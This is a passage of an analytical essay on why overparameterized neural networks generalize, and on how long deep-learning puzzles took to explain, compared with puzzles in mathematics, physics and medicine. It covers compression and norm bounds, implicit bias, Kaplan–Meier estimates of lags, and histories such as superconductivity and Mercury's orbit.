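The simplest generalization bound shows how much has to change. Take one model, chosen before anyone sees the data. The probability that its error on $n$ random examples is more than $\varepsilon$ below its true error is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. If training chooses among $|H|$ models, the probability that any of them is this misleading is at most $|H|$ times as large. Setting that equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

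$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

A network with a million 32-bit weights has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln|H|$ is about 22 million. With 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square-root term in the bound is about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information. Bringing the term below 1 would take more than 11 million examples.

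Now suppose that a compression scheme, fixed before training, can describe the trained network in 8,000 bits. There are only $2^{8{,}000}$ such descriptions, and the square root falls to about 0.24. If the compressed network makes no training errors, its test error is at most 24%, with 95% confidence. The number of weights no longer appears in the calculation. The scheme has to be fixed in advance because otherwise one could assign a one-bit code to whichever network training produced.

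A useful bound therefore needs some property of the trained network that makes it simpler than its number of parameters suggests. Since 2016, theorists have mostly tried the magnitude of its weights and the length of the description needed to specify it.

### Norms and margins

In 2017 Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky bounded the generalization gap by, roughly, a measure of the weights' size divided by the margin and by $\sqrt{n}$. The margin is the correct answer's score minus the highest score among the other answers. They measured size using the spectral norm, the most that a weight matrix can stretch its input. Networks trained on true labels tended to have smaller norms and larger margins than networks trained on random ones, so bounds of this type were generally lower for them.

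Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that these bounds rise with more training data, even as test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on increasingly large sets of MNIST digits, each time until 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10. According to *Re: uniform convergence bounds, you say*, the sequel to the LessWrong essay, the spectral norms grew about in proportion to $n$. The bounds divide these norms by only $\sqrt{n}$, so they rose too.

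They also constructed a case in which a whole family of bounds must fail. Each input has a few coordinates that carry a signal and a great many that carry random noise. A linear classifier takes one gradient step, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of 1 or −1. Suppose there are 100 examples and a million noise coordinates, scaled so that each example's noise has length 1, and that the signal contributes 0.5 toward the correct answer:

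| Example | From the signal | From the noise | Total | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 0.5 | about 1 | about 1.5 | yes |
| New example | 0.5 | about ±0.01 | about 0.5 | yes |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 0.5 | about −1 | about −0.5 | no |

The classifier has memorized the training noise, but this hardly affects its predictions on new examples, whose noise is almost perpendicular to the training noise. Reversing the noise in every training example makes the classifier get all of them wrong.

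The reversed dataset is as likely to occur as the original because the noise is symmetric. Most of these bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires that on nearly every possible dataset, every classifier in the class has similar training and test error. Here the trained classifier has 100% error on the reversed dataset and near zero error on new examples, so the bound has to be close to 1, even if the class is restricted to classifiers that training actually produces.

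Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. It did well on new points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network got every one wrong. Its decision boundary bulged around the training points and ran between the spheres elsewhere. Nagarajan and Kolter speculated that SGD generally finds classifiers that are simple at large scale and complicated close to the training data.

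The proof covers bounds that limit the gap between training and test error in both directions, and in the example the high error is on the reversed training set. The proof might therefore not apply to a bound that only limits how far test error can exceed training error. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that it still applies to many supposedly one-directional bounds, and the LessWrong author reports little practical success since.

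### Short descriptions

The compression idea has been more successful. A more general version of the counting bound gives each model $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, chosen before seeing the data, and replaces $\ln|H|$ with $\ln(1/P(h))$. If all models are equally probable, this is the counting bound, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes. If simple models are more probable, a network from an enormous class can still have a useful bound. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a distribution over models. This saves bits when many nearby settings of the network's weights work equally well, as in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument for flat minima.

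Bounds of this kind also pass the random-label test. Anyone who has the pictures and a network that memorized their random labels can recover all 50,000 labels, so the network's description can't normally be shorter than the labels, which take about 166,000 bits for ten classes. At that length the square root in the bound is about 1.07, so the bound guarantees nothing about the network, which in fact can't generalize.

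In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on MNIST that were informative when the labels were true but not when they were noisy. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues showed that, with at least 95% probability, a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6%. Later work extended such bounds to language models with billions of weights, but had to adapt the formula because a model's loss on a token has no upper limit and the tokens in a text are not independent. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recent bounds get tighter as models grow, because larger trained models can often be stored in less memory than smaller ones.

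These are the strongest results in the classical tradition, and the sphere example doesn't contradict them, since a bound that is uninformative for one dataset can be informative for another. But these bounds are computed only after training. Someone trains a network, compresses it, measures its training error and computes a limit on its test error. The calculation doesn't show why training produced a network that compresses so well, and a limit of 16.6% doesn't predict how far below 16.6% the error will be.

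### What gradient descent prefers

One candidate for that missing reason is implicit bias, an undesigned preference for some solutions over others. Zhang's group described the simplest case. Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, whose input is (1, 2) and answer is 5. Every pair with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits it, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Each gradient step moves the weights along the input, so a run that starts at (0, 0) can only reach multiples of (1, 2), and it ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest norm. As the double descent case showed, this preference can make overfitting benign in linear regression.

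Theorists have proved that training also favors particular solutions in other settings. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that certain classifiers, trained long enough, approach the solution with the largest margin. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first and weaker ones later, which may help separate signal from noise.

Zhang's group warned that a solution with a smaller norm does not always generalize better. They fitted MNIST with a kernel method, which is linear regression on a very large set of fixed features. The solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Norm can help to choose among solutions built on the same features, but here it was a misleading way to compare different features.

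The optimizer may not be the main source of the preference. Jonas Geiping and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent trained large ResNets nearly as well as SGD did, so the noise in SGD isn't essential. In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used no gradients at all. They drew random weights until a network fit its data, and found that such networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Random drawing can only fit small problems, so this is weak evidence about large networks, but it suggests that, among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize can greatly outnumber those that don't.

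Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, gives one explanation. Many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to take up more of the weight space. Readers debated this under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, another essay by the LessWrong author. Several commenters who know the theory objected that it describes Bayesian learning rather than SGD, and that it shows why networks reach some solutions more often than others but not that those solutions are good.

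### Exact predictions for linearized networks

In the lazy regime, theorists can go further than bounds and calculate the test error itself. They work with the network's linear approximation around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This is linear regression in which the gradients serve as fixed features. The neural tangent kernel is the dot product of the gradients for two inputs, and it measures how much training on one input changes the prediction for the other.

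The kernel and the data together divide any target function into independent patterns, each with a strength $s_i$. When the network trains with small steps and no weight decay on squared error, it learns about this fraction of each pattern:

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i + c}$$

where $c$ is the number that makes all the fractions add up to the number of training examples. Suppose there are ten patterns of strength 1 and a thousand of strength 0.001. With 19 examples, $c$ is about 0.1, so the network learns about 91% of each strong pattern and 1% of each weak one. The unlearned parts, scaled up by a factor for overfitting, give the test error. If the target consists mostly of strong patterns, 19 examples are nearly enough.

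This calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the theory explains why having more weights than examples needn't hurt generalization. It also links the functions a network tends to learn to its architecture, which determines the kernel. The theory's predictions match experiments on realistic data.

But the calculation leaves out feature learning, so it often overestimates how much data a real network needs. While writing the 2026 essays, the LessWrong author became more optimistic about other infinite-width theories, including those in which features change, but still thinks none of them addresses the puzzles raised by the 2016 and 2019 papers.

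### Whether the puzzle is solved

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that much of this was never a puzzle. He writes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." His example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits a straight line when the data lie on one, but it also fits pure noise. A flexible model with a preference for simple solutions therefore reproduces what Zhang's group found, and PAC-Bayes theory, which dates from the 1990s, already covers such models. A commenter on the LessWrong essay similarly objects that a standard 2014 textbook covered both PAC-Bayes and a method of dividing a large class of models into simpler ones.

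The polynomial shows that such a combination can work, but since a person chose its preference, it isn't evidence that neural networks have the right one. For networks, Wilson relies on experiments such as those of Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who found that networks favor functions with short descriptions and that larger language models do so more strongly. He accepts a bound as an explanation if it can be computed for an actual trained network and comes close to that network's real error, and he thinks current bounds already go a long way toward meeting this standard. He still considers it an open question why larger models favor compressible solutions more strongly.

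Simon and colleagues agree that deep learning probably favors simple functions, but they include this preference among their ten open directions. They want to know exactly what training minimizes, whether description length, circuit size, weight norm or something else, and in which settings it does so exactly. They also want to know how architecture, data and training together produce the preference. So far, theorists have characterized it precisely only in very specific settings.

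The LessWrong author has a different standard for an adequate theory. It would have to depend on both the algorithm and the data, give up guarantees that hold for every model in a class, and handle classifiers that are complicated near their training points but simple overall. The author doesn't think anyone has produced such a theory, and in the later essay still calls a theory of why SGD on overparameterized networks generalizes "far from established".

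In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the philosophers Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn question what "simple" means in the new explanations. Classical theorems connect generalization to the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas the new explanations appeal to the simplicity of a single model, which depends on the language used to describe it. The number of parameters is not a reliable measure of simplicity either. The functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have one adjustable parameter, yet for any number of examples there is a set of points on which they can produce every possible labeling. The philosophers would be satisfied by a theorem that connects the simplicity of individual models to generalization, or by a good argument that a preference for simple models suits the data.

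They object that the compression bounds are tight only if short descriptions happen to fit the data, which is an assumption about the problem. This objection is only partly fair, because for any particular network one can check the fit and the length of the description, and the guarantee then follows without assuming that the world is simple. The objection is stronger when the bounds are used to explain why networks succeed across so many tasks. Researchers have started to look for that explanation in the data, for example in the statistical regularities of photographs. Damien Teney and colleagues found in 2025 that the usual preference for simple functions suits images well but is not the best choice for some other data, such as tables.

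### Dates

- First sighting: 1995, when Breiman asked why heavily parameterized networks don't overfit. Neyshabur and colleagues documented the effect in controlled experiments in December 2014.
- Recognition: November 2016, with the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues, about 21 years after Breiman's question.
- Tested mechanism: June 2019, a lag of 2.6 years, when Bartlett and colleagues proved that overfitting can be benign in linear regression. Advani and Saxe's explanation for linear models had come in October 2017, after 0.9 years.
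- Predictive account: open, with a lag of just over 10 years by December 2026. Exact formulas cover linearized networks, and for networks that learn features there are only upper limits.
- Settled: open, also with a lag of just over 10 years. Most researchers expect the answer to involve a preference for simple functions, but they disagree about what simplicity means, where the preference comes from and whether existing bounds already explain enough.

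## The eight lags compared

The eight cases have ten sets of dates, because induction heads and in-context learning have separate histories, as do warmup and Adam's advantage over SGD. The last two rows of the table, neural collapse and scaling laws, are shorter cases added for contrast. The number in brackets is the lag in years from recognition, or the case's age in December 2026 if it is still open.

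| Phenomenon | First sighting | Recognition | Tested mechanism | Predictive account | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of stability | 2018 | Mar 2021 | Sep 2022 (1.5) | Oct 2024 (3.6) | open (5.7) |
| Double descent | 1989 | Dec 2018 | Oct 2017 (−1.2) | open (7.9) | open (7.9) |
| Grokking | 2020 | May 2021 | Oct 2022 (1.4) | open (5.5) | open (5.5) |
| Induction circuit | Dec 2021 | Mar 2022 | Mar 2022 (0) | open (4.7) | open (4.7) |
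| In-context learning | 2019 | May 2020 | Nov 2021 (1.5) | open (6.5) | open (6.5) |
| Batch normalization | Feb 2015 | Dec 2017 | Jun 2018 (0.5) | open (9.0) | open (9.0) |
| Warmup | Dec 2015 | Jun 2017 | Oct 2018 (1.3) | open (9.5) | open (9.5) |
| Adam's advantage | Dec 2014 | Dec 2019 | Feb 2024 (4.2) | open (7.0) | open (7.0) |
| Flat minima | 1994 | Sep 2016 | Jul 2023 (6.8) | open (10.2) | open (10.2) |
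| Generalization with excess parameters | 1995 | Nov 2016 | Jun 2019 (2.6) | open (10.0) | open (10.0) |
| *Neural collapse* | 2020 | 2020 | 2021 (about 1) | 2021 (about 1) | 2021 (about 1) |
| *Scaling laws* | 2017 | 2020 | 2020 (under 1) | partial, 2026 (about 6) | open (over 6) |

Researchers have found a tested mechanism for each of the ten main entries, usually within two years. Only the edge of stability has a predictive account, and none of the ten is settled.

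### Neural collapse and scaling laws

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied classifiers that keep training after they classify every training example correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for examples of the same class shrink toward a single point, the class mean. The class means also spread out evenly around their common center, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. Measured from that center, the angle between any two of $C$ class means has cosine $-1/(C-1)$, so it is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 for ten.

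According to Simon and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues explained this arrangement in 2021 as the lowest-energy one when training uses the cross-entropy loss and a little weight decay. Roughly, the loss falls as the classes move apart, while weight decay limits how far they can go. The theory came after the measurement, but it has no constant that could have been adjusted to fit the angle. Simon and colleagues mention no rival explanation, so 2021 is a defensible, though generous, date for all three later markers.

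Much of the interest in neural collapse came from the hope that it would help explain generalization. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse can fail to appear on test data, and that in several settings more collapse on the training data was associated with worse test performance. Theorists explained the geometry quickly, but their work did little to explain generalization.

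Scaling laws have a longer history. Hestness and colleagues measured them in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues established them for language models in 2020. The same year, Sharma and Kaplan linked the test error in regression to the number of dimensions in which the data really varies, which gives a mechanism for the scaling in a solvable setting. Predicting the exponents for real language models took much longer.

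Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted one of them, the exponent for the amount of training data. Their argument is that a model can use a word $n$ tokens back only if the training text is long enough to reveal a correlation over that distance. Correlations in text weaken with distance as $n^{-\beta}$, and the sampling noise in a text of $P$ tokens is about $P^{-1/2}$. The two are equal at a distance of $P^{1/(2\beta)}$, so that is how far back the model can usefully look. The uncertainty about the next token falls toward its floor as $n^{-\gamma}$ when the model sees $n$ earlier tokens. Putting these together, the loss above its floor should fall as

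$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, the measured values were $\gamma = 0.325$ and $\beta = 0.88$, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. The losses of small GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models agreed with both predictions within measurement error. But the test covered only dependencies a few tens of tokens long, and measuring $\gamma$ required training language models. The formula also doesn't cover the exponents for model size and compute, so the table lists this as a partial predictive account.

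Other researchers doubt that the data determines the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that it is always one third, because of how the softmax behaves when one answer is much more likely than the others. They think the data changes only the constant in front. Ten times more data would reduce the excess loss by about 54% if the exponent is one third, but by 35% if it is 0.185 and 28% if it is 0.141. The two groups study somewhat different conditions, since Liu and Gore consider large models that see each token about once, so both could be right within their own range. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found power laws even when the correlations in the data had no power-law structure. In October 2026, Enoch and Dohmatob's *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* still described first-principles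 explanations as limited "even in simple settings".

### What an average leaves out

Leaving open cases, which statisticians call censored, out of the average lag makes a field look faster than it is, because slow cases are the most likely to still be open.

By the end of 2021, nine of the ten phenomena had been recognized. The tenth, induction heads, followed in March 2022 with Olsson's study. Five of the nine already had a tested mechanism, after lags of 0, 0.5, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.6 years, counting double descent as 0 because its mechanism came before recognition. Those five lags averaged 1.2 years. The other four phenomena have since gotten a tested mechanism too, and the average for all nine is now 2.2 years. Including those four at their ages in 2021 would have raised the average at the time to only 1.6 years.

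### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The Kaplan–Meier method uses each open case for as long as researchers have observed it. At every lag where some puzzle is resolved, it asks what share of the puzzles still running at that lag survived it, and then multiplies these shares together:

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $\hat S(t)$ is the estimated share of puzzles still unexplained after $t$ years, $d_i$ is the number resolved at lag $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still under observation just before it. A case that was 0.8 years old at the end of 2021 counts in $n_i$ at 0.5 years but not at 1.3, because it had not yet been observed for that long.

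In the 2021 example, grokking was 0.6 years old, the edge of stability 0.8, Adam's advantage 2.0 and flat minima 5.2.

| Lag (years) | Still running | Resolved | Surviving share | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Double descent | 8/9 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 8 | Batch normalization | 7/8 | 0.78 |
| 1.3 | 5 | Warmup | 4/5 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 4 | In-context learning | 3/4 | 0.47 |
| 2.6 | 2 | Generalization | 1/2 | 0.23 |

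The estimate drops below one half at 1.5 years, so that is the estimated median lag. The true median of the nine was also 1.5 years. The close match is partly luck with so few cases, but the method clearly did better than the plain average.

By December 2026 all ten clocks have reached a tested mechanism. Because no cases are censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is the share still unresolved at each lag: 0.8 immediately after recognition, 0.7 after half a year, 0.5 after 1.4 years, 0.3 after 1.5, 0.1 after 4.2 and zero after 6.8. The median is 1.4 years.

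No case has a settled account yet, so every $d_i$ is zero and the estimate stays at 1 up to 10.2 years, the age of the oldest case. There is therefore no median, and the method gives no estimate beyond that age.

### Resolutions per puzzle-year

A cruder measure is the number of resolutions divided by the total time the puzzles were open. Each puzzle contributes the years from its recognition until it reached the marker, or until now if it hasn't.

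| Marker | Resolutions | Puzzle-years | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested mechanism | 10 | 19.8 | 0.51 |
| Predictive account | 1 | 73.9 | 0.014 |
| Settled | 0 | 76.0 | 0 |

At a constant rate of 0.51 per year, a puzzle has about a 40% chance of getting a tested mechanism in any given year. Predictive accounts have appeared about once every 74 puzzle-years.

None of the puzzles was settled in 76 puzzle-years, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.04 per year. At that rate, the chance of seeing no resolutions would be $e^{-3.04}$, or about 5%. A much higher rate is therefore unlikely, and the median time to settle such a puzzle is probably at least 17 years. This assumes that the cases are independent, which they aren't. A good theory of feature learning, for example, might settle double descent, grokking and the generalization puzzle together.

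### Moving the start and reclassifying a case

The lag to a tested mechanism depends heavily on the starting date. Measured from first sighting (taken as mid-year where only the year is known), the median rises from 1.4 to 3.3 years and the mean from 2.0 to 10.6, while the rate falls from 0.51 to 0.09 per year. Most of the change comes from three old observations: Vallet's experiments of 1989, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's paper of 1994 and Breiman's question of 1995. Hardly anyone worked on these as puzzles about deep networks for about two decades or more, so the longer lag reflects neglect as well as difficulty.

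The tested mechanism for flat minima is a proof about some two-layer networks, and a skeptic could say it doesn't show that flatness is a cause in the sense people care about. Counting flat minima as an open case lowers the mean lag of the resolved cases from 2.0 to 1.4 years, even though researchers would then have explained less. The Kaplan–Meier estimate accounts for the open case. Its median is still 1.4 years, but the curve levels off at 0.1 instead of reaching zero, and the rate drops to 0.39.

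The results for settled accounts depend heavily on how the edge of stability is defined. If the puzzle were only why the sharpness stops at $2/\eta$, and not also why it rises, it could be called settled in 2026, about five years after recognition, when Berthier and then Regis and Chewi connected the existing models. Nine puzzles had been under observation that long (the induction circuit is only 4.7 years old), so the estimated share still unsettled after five years would fall from 1 to 8/9. The rate of settlement would rise from zero to about 0.013 per year, which implies that half of such puzzles take over 50 years to settle. This forecast deserves little weight because it depends on how one defines a single puzzle.

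### Lessons from mathematical conjectures

People have made the same kind of measurement for mathematical conjectures, which are easier to date because a proof usually settles them. In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland used the time it took to solve 18 problems to estimate a 50% chance that somebody would resolve P versus NP by 2024. (The problem is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) Readers objected that the sample contained only solved problems.

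Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, collected 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. They could not reject a constant solution rate of 0.01 per year, an average wait of 100 years, but cautioned that the data were too sparse and the number of mathematicians had grown too fast for a firm conclusion. They gave P versus NP a 41% chance of being resolved by 2024, which did not happen. That figure seems to be the chance, at 0.01 per year, of a solution within 53 years of the problem's formulation in 1971. Since the problem was still open in 2012, the same rate gives only about 11% by 2024.

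Bergal applied the Kaplan–Meier method to a similar list from Wikipedia in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts. The fitted curve gave a half-life of 117 years, while Hisano and Sornette's rate implies 69 years. These estimates differ by a factor of 1.7 even though they come from much the same material, which suggests that any estimate from ten neural network puzzles will be imprecise.

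A previously constant rate can also change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. AI systems and people working with them had resolved 32 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The highest total for any earlier year was four. A rate fitted to the data up to 2025 would have underestimated 2026 by well over an order of magnitude.

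### Which puzzles get onto the list

Ranking by mentions is a clear rule, but it favors famous problems, and fame depends partly on how long a problem has been open. Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove, since conjectures tend to get recorded only if they resist proof for a long time. Bergal points to a bias in the other direction, that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody eventually solved it.

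Both biases probably affect deep learning. Its best-known puzzles attract a lot of attention. Jeffares and van der Schaar counted 389 papers at three major conferences in 2024 that contained the phrase "double descent", "grokking" or "lottery ticket". An oddity that its discoverers explain in the same paper, or that a colleague traces to a bug a month later, never gets a name. Adding ten such puzzles, each explained after 0.2 years, to the ten on the list would cut the median lag to a tested mechanism from 1.4 years to 0.2. Anyone choosing puzzles to write about in 2026 is also likely to choose ones that are still puzzling, which makes the record for settled accounts look worse than it is.

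Fixing the list before knowing the outcomes would avoid this problem. METR's *Q* (2026), a research note on how much AI has sped up discovery, suggests the rate of solving problems on existing lists, such as Hilbert's, as a crude metric for mathematics. The equivalent for deep learning might be to trace what became of every phenomenon presented at the 2019 ICML workshop, including the forgotten ones.

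### What the quick and slow cases share

With those reservations, the cases that were explained quickly have some features in common. Edge of stability, double descent, grokking and the induction circuit had a median lag of 0.7 years to a tested mechanism. Each concerns a specific curve or mechanism that anyone can reproduce with little compute, and each also appears in a small model that theorists can solve or take apart. The other six cases ask why something works, or whether it does, and their median lag is about 2 years. In several of them, researchers don't agree on what to measure. Flatness has many versions, in-context learning has at least two measures, and the simplicity that is supposed to explain generalization has no accepted definition.

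Ten cases are too few to rule out chance, and there are exceptions. "Why does batch normalization help?" is a broad question, but it had a tested mechanism after half a year. Its inventors had made a specific claim that others could test by training a few image networks. The generalization puzzle is even broader, yet Bartlett's group had a proof for linear regression within three years. A solvable toy model is often enough to reach this marker, even for a broad question.

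The traits of the quick cases are a poorer guide to predictive accounts. Double descent and grokking have all of them, and neither has a theory that gives correct numbers for ordinary networks. Scaling laws have had numbers to match since 2017 and many solvable models, but the measured exponents are not very precise. Liu and Gore cite 0.28 for the effect of data in DeepMind's Chinchilla models and 0.37 from a later replication. It seems to matter more what the number depends on:

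| Phenomenon | Number to match | What it depends on | Predictive account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | Angle between class means | Number of classes | about 1 year |
| Edge of stability | Sharpness at the plateau | Learning rate | 3.6 years |
| Scaling laws | Exponent for data | Disputed: text statistics, or nothing specific to the data | partial, about 6 years |
| Grokking | Length of the delay | Data, initial weights, regularization, optimizer | open, 5.5 years |
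| Double descent | Position and height of the peak | Data, label noise, architecture, training time | open, 7.9 years |

In the two quick cases, the number depends on one thing the experimenter chooses before training. The peak in double descent depends on how many examples the network can fit, which nobody knows without training it.

The two quick successes were quick partly because they answered narrower questions. Theorists explained the angles in neural collapse but not their connection to generalization. At the edge of stability, they explained the level at which sharpness plateaus but not why it rises to that level.

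This pattern was derived from the cases, so it fits them but has not yet predicted anything. Scaling laws could test it. If Liu and Gore are right that the exponents are the same for all such models, researchers should be able to confirm that within a few years by training models on texts with very different statistics and measuring the slopes. If the slopes instead change with the text and Cagnetta's formula gives the right values, the exponent still depends on only two measurable quantities, so a full predictive account should also come fairly soon. Another decade without such an account would count against the pattern.

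## How long puzzles lasted in physics and biology

Physicists and doctors have had longer to explain their puzzles than deep learning researchers have. For each case, the table gives the time from the first report of an oddity to the explanation that most researchers came to accept. That explanation has to work for the actual planet or metal, so these lags are more comparable to the time to a predictive account in deep learning than to the time to a tested mechanism. Among the deep learning puzzles, only the edge of stability has a predictive account.

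| Puzzle | Reported | Explained | Lag in years | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownian motion | 1827 | 1905 | 78 | A prediction that a microscope could test |
| General anesthesia | 1846 | open | 180 | The drugs' decisive targets, and how the brain loses consciousness |
| Source of the Sun's energy | 1848 | 1939 | 91 | Nuclear physics |
| Mercury's orbit | 1859 | 1915 | 56 | A new theory of gravity |
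| Aspirin | 1897 | 1971 | 74 | Knowledge of the substances it blocks |
| Superconductivity | 1911 | 1957 | 46 | Quantum mechanics, then the idea of paired electrons |
| Lithium for bipolar disorder | 1949 | open | 77 | An account of the illness |
| Solar neutrino deficit | 1968 | 2001–2002 | 33–34 | A detector for every type of neutrino |
| Fractional quantum Hall effect | 1982 | 1983 | 1 | A formula for the electrons' joint state |
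| High-temperature superconductivity | 1986 | open | 40 | Agreement on what pairs the electrons |

### Missing theories and instruments

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced that Mercury's orbit was slowly turning in a way that Newton's law of gravity could not fully explain. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds per century, or a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier suspected unseen matter close to the Sun. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity gave the extra turn per orbit as

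$$\frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a(1-e^2)}$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ the orbit's average radius and $e$ its eccentricity. For Mercury this is $5.0\times10^{-7}$ radians. Over the 415 orbits in a century it adds up to 43 arcseconds, with no constant to adjust.

The botanist Robert Brown described the jiggling of tiny particles in water in 1827. By the late nineteenth century some physicists suspected that molecules were hitting the particles, but attempts to measure a particle's speed failed because the particles change direction too often. Einstein's 1905 paper instead predicted how far a particle typically ends up from its starting point, a distance that grows with the square root of time. A sphere one micrometer across should move about 0.9 micrometers in a second and 7 in a minute. Jean Perrin confirmed the theory in experiments from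 1908 on.

Physicists proposed the right explanation for the solar neutrino puzzle almost at once. Fusion in the Sun releases neutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything. In 1968 Raymond Davis announced that a tank holding 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid had caught fewer neutrinos than Bahcall had predicted (Bahcall, 2000, *How the Sun Shines*). The next year, Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo suggested that neutrinos change type on the way to Earth, so Davis's tank missed some of them.

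The obvious alternative was that the solar model was wrong. The predicted number of neutrinos depends on roughly the 25th power of the Sun's central temperature, so a core only 4% cooler would produce a third as many. But measurements of the Sun's vibrations later matched the solar model's temperatures to about 0.1%. In 2001 and 2002, an observatory in Sudbury, Canada, counted neutrinos of every type. The total agreed with the solar model, and only about a third were of the type Davis could detect.

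### Known equations, no answer

In 1911, Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some materials at low temperatures. *Failed theories of superconductivity* (Schmalian, 2010) describes the problem as hopeless before quantum mechanics arrived in 1925–1926. In 1922, Einstein proposed that the current ran along closed chains of molecules. If so, it would have been unable to cross from one superconductor to another, but Kamerlingh Onnes showed that it passed from lead to tin.

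Theorists used quantum mechanics to explain magnetism and ordinary conduction within a few years of its development, but took 31 years to explain superconductivity. Niels Bohr withdrew a theory of superconductivity at the proof stage after Felix Bloch criticized it, and Bloch joked that every such theory could be disproved. Landau, Heisenberg, Born and Feynman also tried to explain it and failed.

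One obstacle was the natural but wrong assumption that a superconductor is simply a perfect conductor. A perfect conductor would trap whatever magnetic field was present when it cooled. In 1933 Walter Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that superconductors push the field out regardless of their history. Fritz and Heinz London soon described this with an equation, two decades before anyone had a mechanism. Heisenberg still treated perfect conductivity as the primary fact after the Second World War.

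In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer showed that vibrations of the metal's atoms can bind electrons into pairs. The energy that protects the pairs is roughly

$$\Delta \approx 2\hbar\omega\, e^{-1/(NV)}$$

where $\hbar\omega$ is a typical vibration energy, $N$ measures how many electrons are available and $V$ is the strength of the attraction. If $NV$ is 0.2, the exponential is about 0.007, so the effect is tiny. It is also invisible to the usual method of starting from an ordinary metal and adding corrections in powers of $V$, because every one of those corrections is zero.

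The fractional quantum Hall effect also involves many interacting electrons, but it was explained within about a year. In 1982 Daniel Tsui, Horst Störmer and Arthur Gossard found that electrons in a thin layer, under a strong magnetic field, have a sideways conductance of one third of the basic unit, e²/h. Robert Laughlin guessed a formula for the electrons' joint quantum state and checked it against exact solutions for a few electrons. His formula explained one third and similar fractions, but other fractions needed further work.

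In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered superconductors that work at higher temperatures than the 1957 mechanism easily allows. After 40 years, no theory of how they work has won general acceptance. *The battle of High Temperature Superconductivity* compared the theoretical dispute in 2015 to a war that was still raging. *myPhysmatics* (2025) includes a remark from about 2006 by a physicist named Greene, who wasn't worried after "a mere 20 years" because the original puzzle of superconductivity had taken almost 50 to solve.

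### Drugs that worked first

Felix Hoffmann made pure aspirin at Bayer in 1897. In 1971 John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever. The discovery could not have come much earlier, because chemists worked out the structure of prostaglandins only around 1960.

William Morton demonstrated ether anesthesia in Boston in 1846. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Charles Overton found that the better an anesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs. Researchers took this to mean that anesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984, Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anesthetics also inhibit a purified, fat-free protein at concentrations similar to those that cause anesthesia. Most researchers now think that proteins, rather than membranes, are the main targets. Different anesthetics act on different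 proteins, and researchers still dispute how these effects cause unconsciousness.

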